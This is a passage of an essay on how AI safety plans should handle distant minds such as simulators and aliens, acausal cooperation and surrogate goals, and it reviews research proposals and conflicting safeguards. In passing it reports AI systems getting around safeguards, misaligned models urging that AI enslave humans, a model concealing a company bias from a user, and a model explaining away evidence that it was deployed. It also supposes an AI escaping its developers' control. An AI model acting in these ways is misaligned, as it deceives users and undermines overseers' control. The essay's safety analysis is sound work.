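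Developers could also remove the option with an ordinary safety rule. In DiGiovanni's example, they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human, and thinks it would add very little risk. That may be too optimistic. Claude Mythos 5 explained away nearly every sign that it was on the real internet, and an AI motivated to change its values might just as easily wrongly conclude that no human was left to consult.

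Under this agenda, researchers would test whether current models endorse rash commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. They would also work out when each side has a reason to accept such an improvement, and use the results to persuade AI companies to keep the option open where this takes little effort. Finally, they would prepare to hand the remaining theoretical questions, which make up much of the problem, to AI assistants.

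DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help. He also admits that attempts to protect that option could have large harmful side effects. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, the group has reported on its first tests and is building a benchmark of how well models reason about safe Pareto improvements, but it has too few people to move quickly.

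### A proposal for an acausal safety team

A funding proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, deals with influence by correlation. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen want to improve how AI systems reason about decision theory. They think an otherwise safe AI could lose all of humanity's resources if it handled such influence badly, and could multiply the value we create if it handled it well.

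The team would use its own benchmark to measure how well models understand each decision theory and which one they favour. It would then change a model in one area, such as its stated opinions, and see whether its choices in specific problems changed too. It would also write training examples and prompts, as well as instructions for the people who rate models' answers, and try to persuade AI companies to use them.

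Some of this work could be useful even if no distant minds exist. Many copies of a model give advice at the same time, and a shortcut no longer saves drivers time if every copy recommends it. The team would like a model to check whether its advice would still be good if every copy gave it.

The team argues that this work is urgent because a decision theory can perpetuate itself. An AI that follows causal decision theory and can influence how its successors reason would want them to reason in much the same way. It wouldn't necessarily change its mind if it became more intelligent. Early AI systems could also influence what humans think, since most people have no firm views on decision theory and can consult a chatbot more easily than an expert. The team expects that training models on games against copies of themselves will push them towards causal decision theory, as happened with Kimi K2.6.

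The Kimi experiment shows that training can shift a model's views, but not that the shift would last. Developers can correct a model's reasoning as long as they control its training. The argument for urgency is much stronger if an AI escapes their control or largely decides how to train its successors.

Thomas Larsen, one of the project's funders, thought it somewhat likely that the team would make no progress, and he wasn't sure that progress would do more good than harm. He funded it anyway because he trusted the team and thought somebody should work on the subject. In a later update, Nguyen reported that the team was focusing on how well language models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, partly so that AI assistants could help with its research. That seems sensible, but it is in some tension with the claim that the work can't wait for humans with AI assistants.

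### What the effort would displace

AI systems already fail in ways that researchers can measure. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition that found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, and in some cases as many as half of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI, and it mostly failed to disclose this bias.

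People who work on such failures can often tell whether they are succeeding. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with the best entries from contests that offered people rewards for doing the same. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, and it took one or two days where the contests had taken weeks or months. A lab could not use a comparison like this to find out whether it had pleased its simulators.

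Christiano sympathizes with researchers who find distant superintelligences a distraction, and his view seems right for most safety staff. But moving a few decision theorists to other work wouldn't necessarily do much about current failures. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

Both projects are also very small. The Manifund proposal is mainly for one person's salary, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has too few people for its agenda. A planner who doubts most of the arguments could still welcome work this small, because so few people are doing it. A large programme would be much harder to justify while even a funder is unsure whether success would help. AI companies might bear the greater burden, since both projects are meant to influence how they train models, and every change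 takes time to test and may have side effects.

### Safeguards that pull in opposite directions

A lab that included distant minds in its plan would still have to choose between conflicting safeguards. Arbital's ban on thinking about aliens is incompatible with Bostrom's proposal to respect the cosmic host. Removing discussions of simulators and acausal trade from the training data would make the AI worse at working out what distant minds want, but training it to care about what those minds want would make it easier to manipulate.

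The Manifund proposal aims to make AI systems better at acausal cooperation. The project might also include work to prevent them from learning or revealing harmful information about acausal interactions. Doing both would require knowing which information is harmful, and finding that out might require studying the information.

A lab could try the two safeguards in sequence. Its first advanced AI would avoid the subject, and a later one that people had good reason to trust would consider it. This deferral could fail in the way the Manifund team fears, because the first AI might pass its habits of reasoning on to its successors. The lab's choice would depend more on how much it trusts its AI than on how likely it thinks aliens are.

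### Five entities and three questions

Planners should include an entity in the plan if it can affect what we care about, some design choice depends on it, and we know which option it favours. If we don't know which option, they should defer the question and at most try to keep options open.

Whether a plan should consider an entity can depend on the choice being made. The possibility that we live in a simulation doesn't help a lab decide whether to hurry towards superintelligence, because different simulators might want opposite things. It is a somewhat clearer reason not to run billions of detailed simulations of our ancestors, which might overload the simulators' computer.

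| Entity | Can it affect what we care about? | Does any design choice depend on it? | Do we know which way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy past the event horizon, with no minds whose choices match ours | Not from now on | Not if we avoid goals, such as maximising average welfare, that make an AI's choices depend on it | No need to know, if we avoid such goals |
| Distant superintelligence | Only by correlation, or through what our AI believes about it | Yes: how an AI reasons about distant minds, and what it may do as a result | Towards limits on what the AI may do; unknown for cooperation |
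| Aliens who might one day meet us | Perhaps, in hundreds of millions of years | Yes, for an AI that leaves Earth for good | Towards hiding Earth's location; unknown for how fast to expand |
| Simulators | Yes, if they exist | Perhaps: when to build superintelligence, and whether to run huge simulations | Unknown for timing; weakly against huge simulations |
| Superintelligence that humans build | Yes | Yes: its training, goals and safeguards | Often, for example towards reasoning that people can check |
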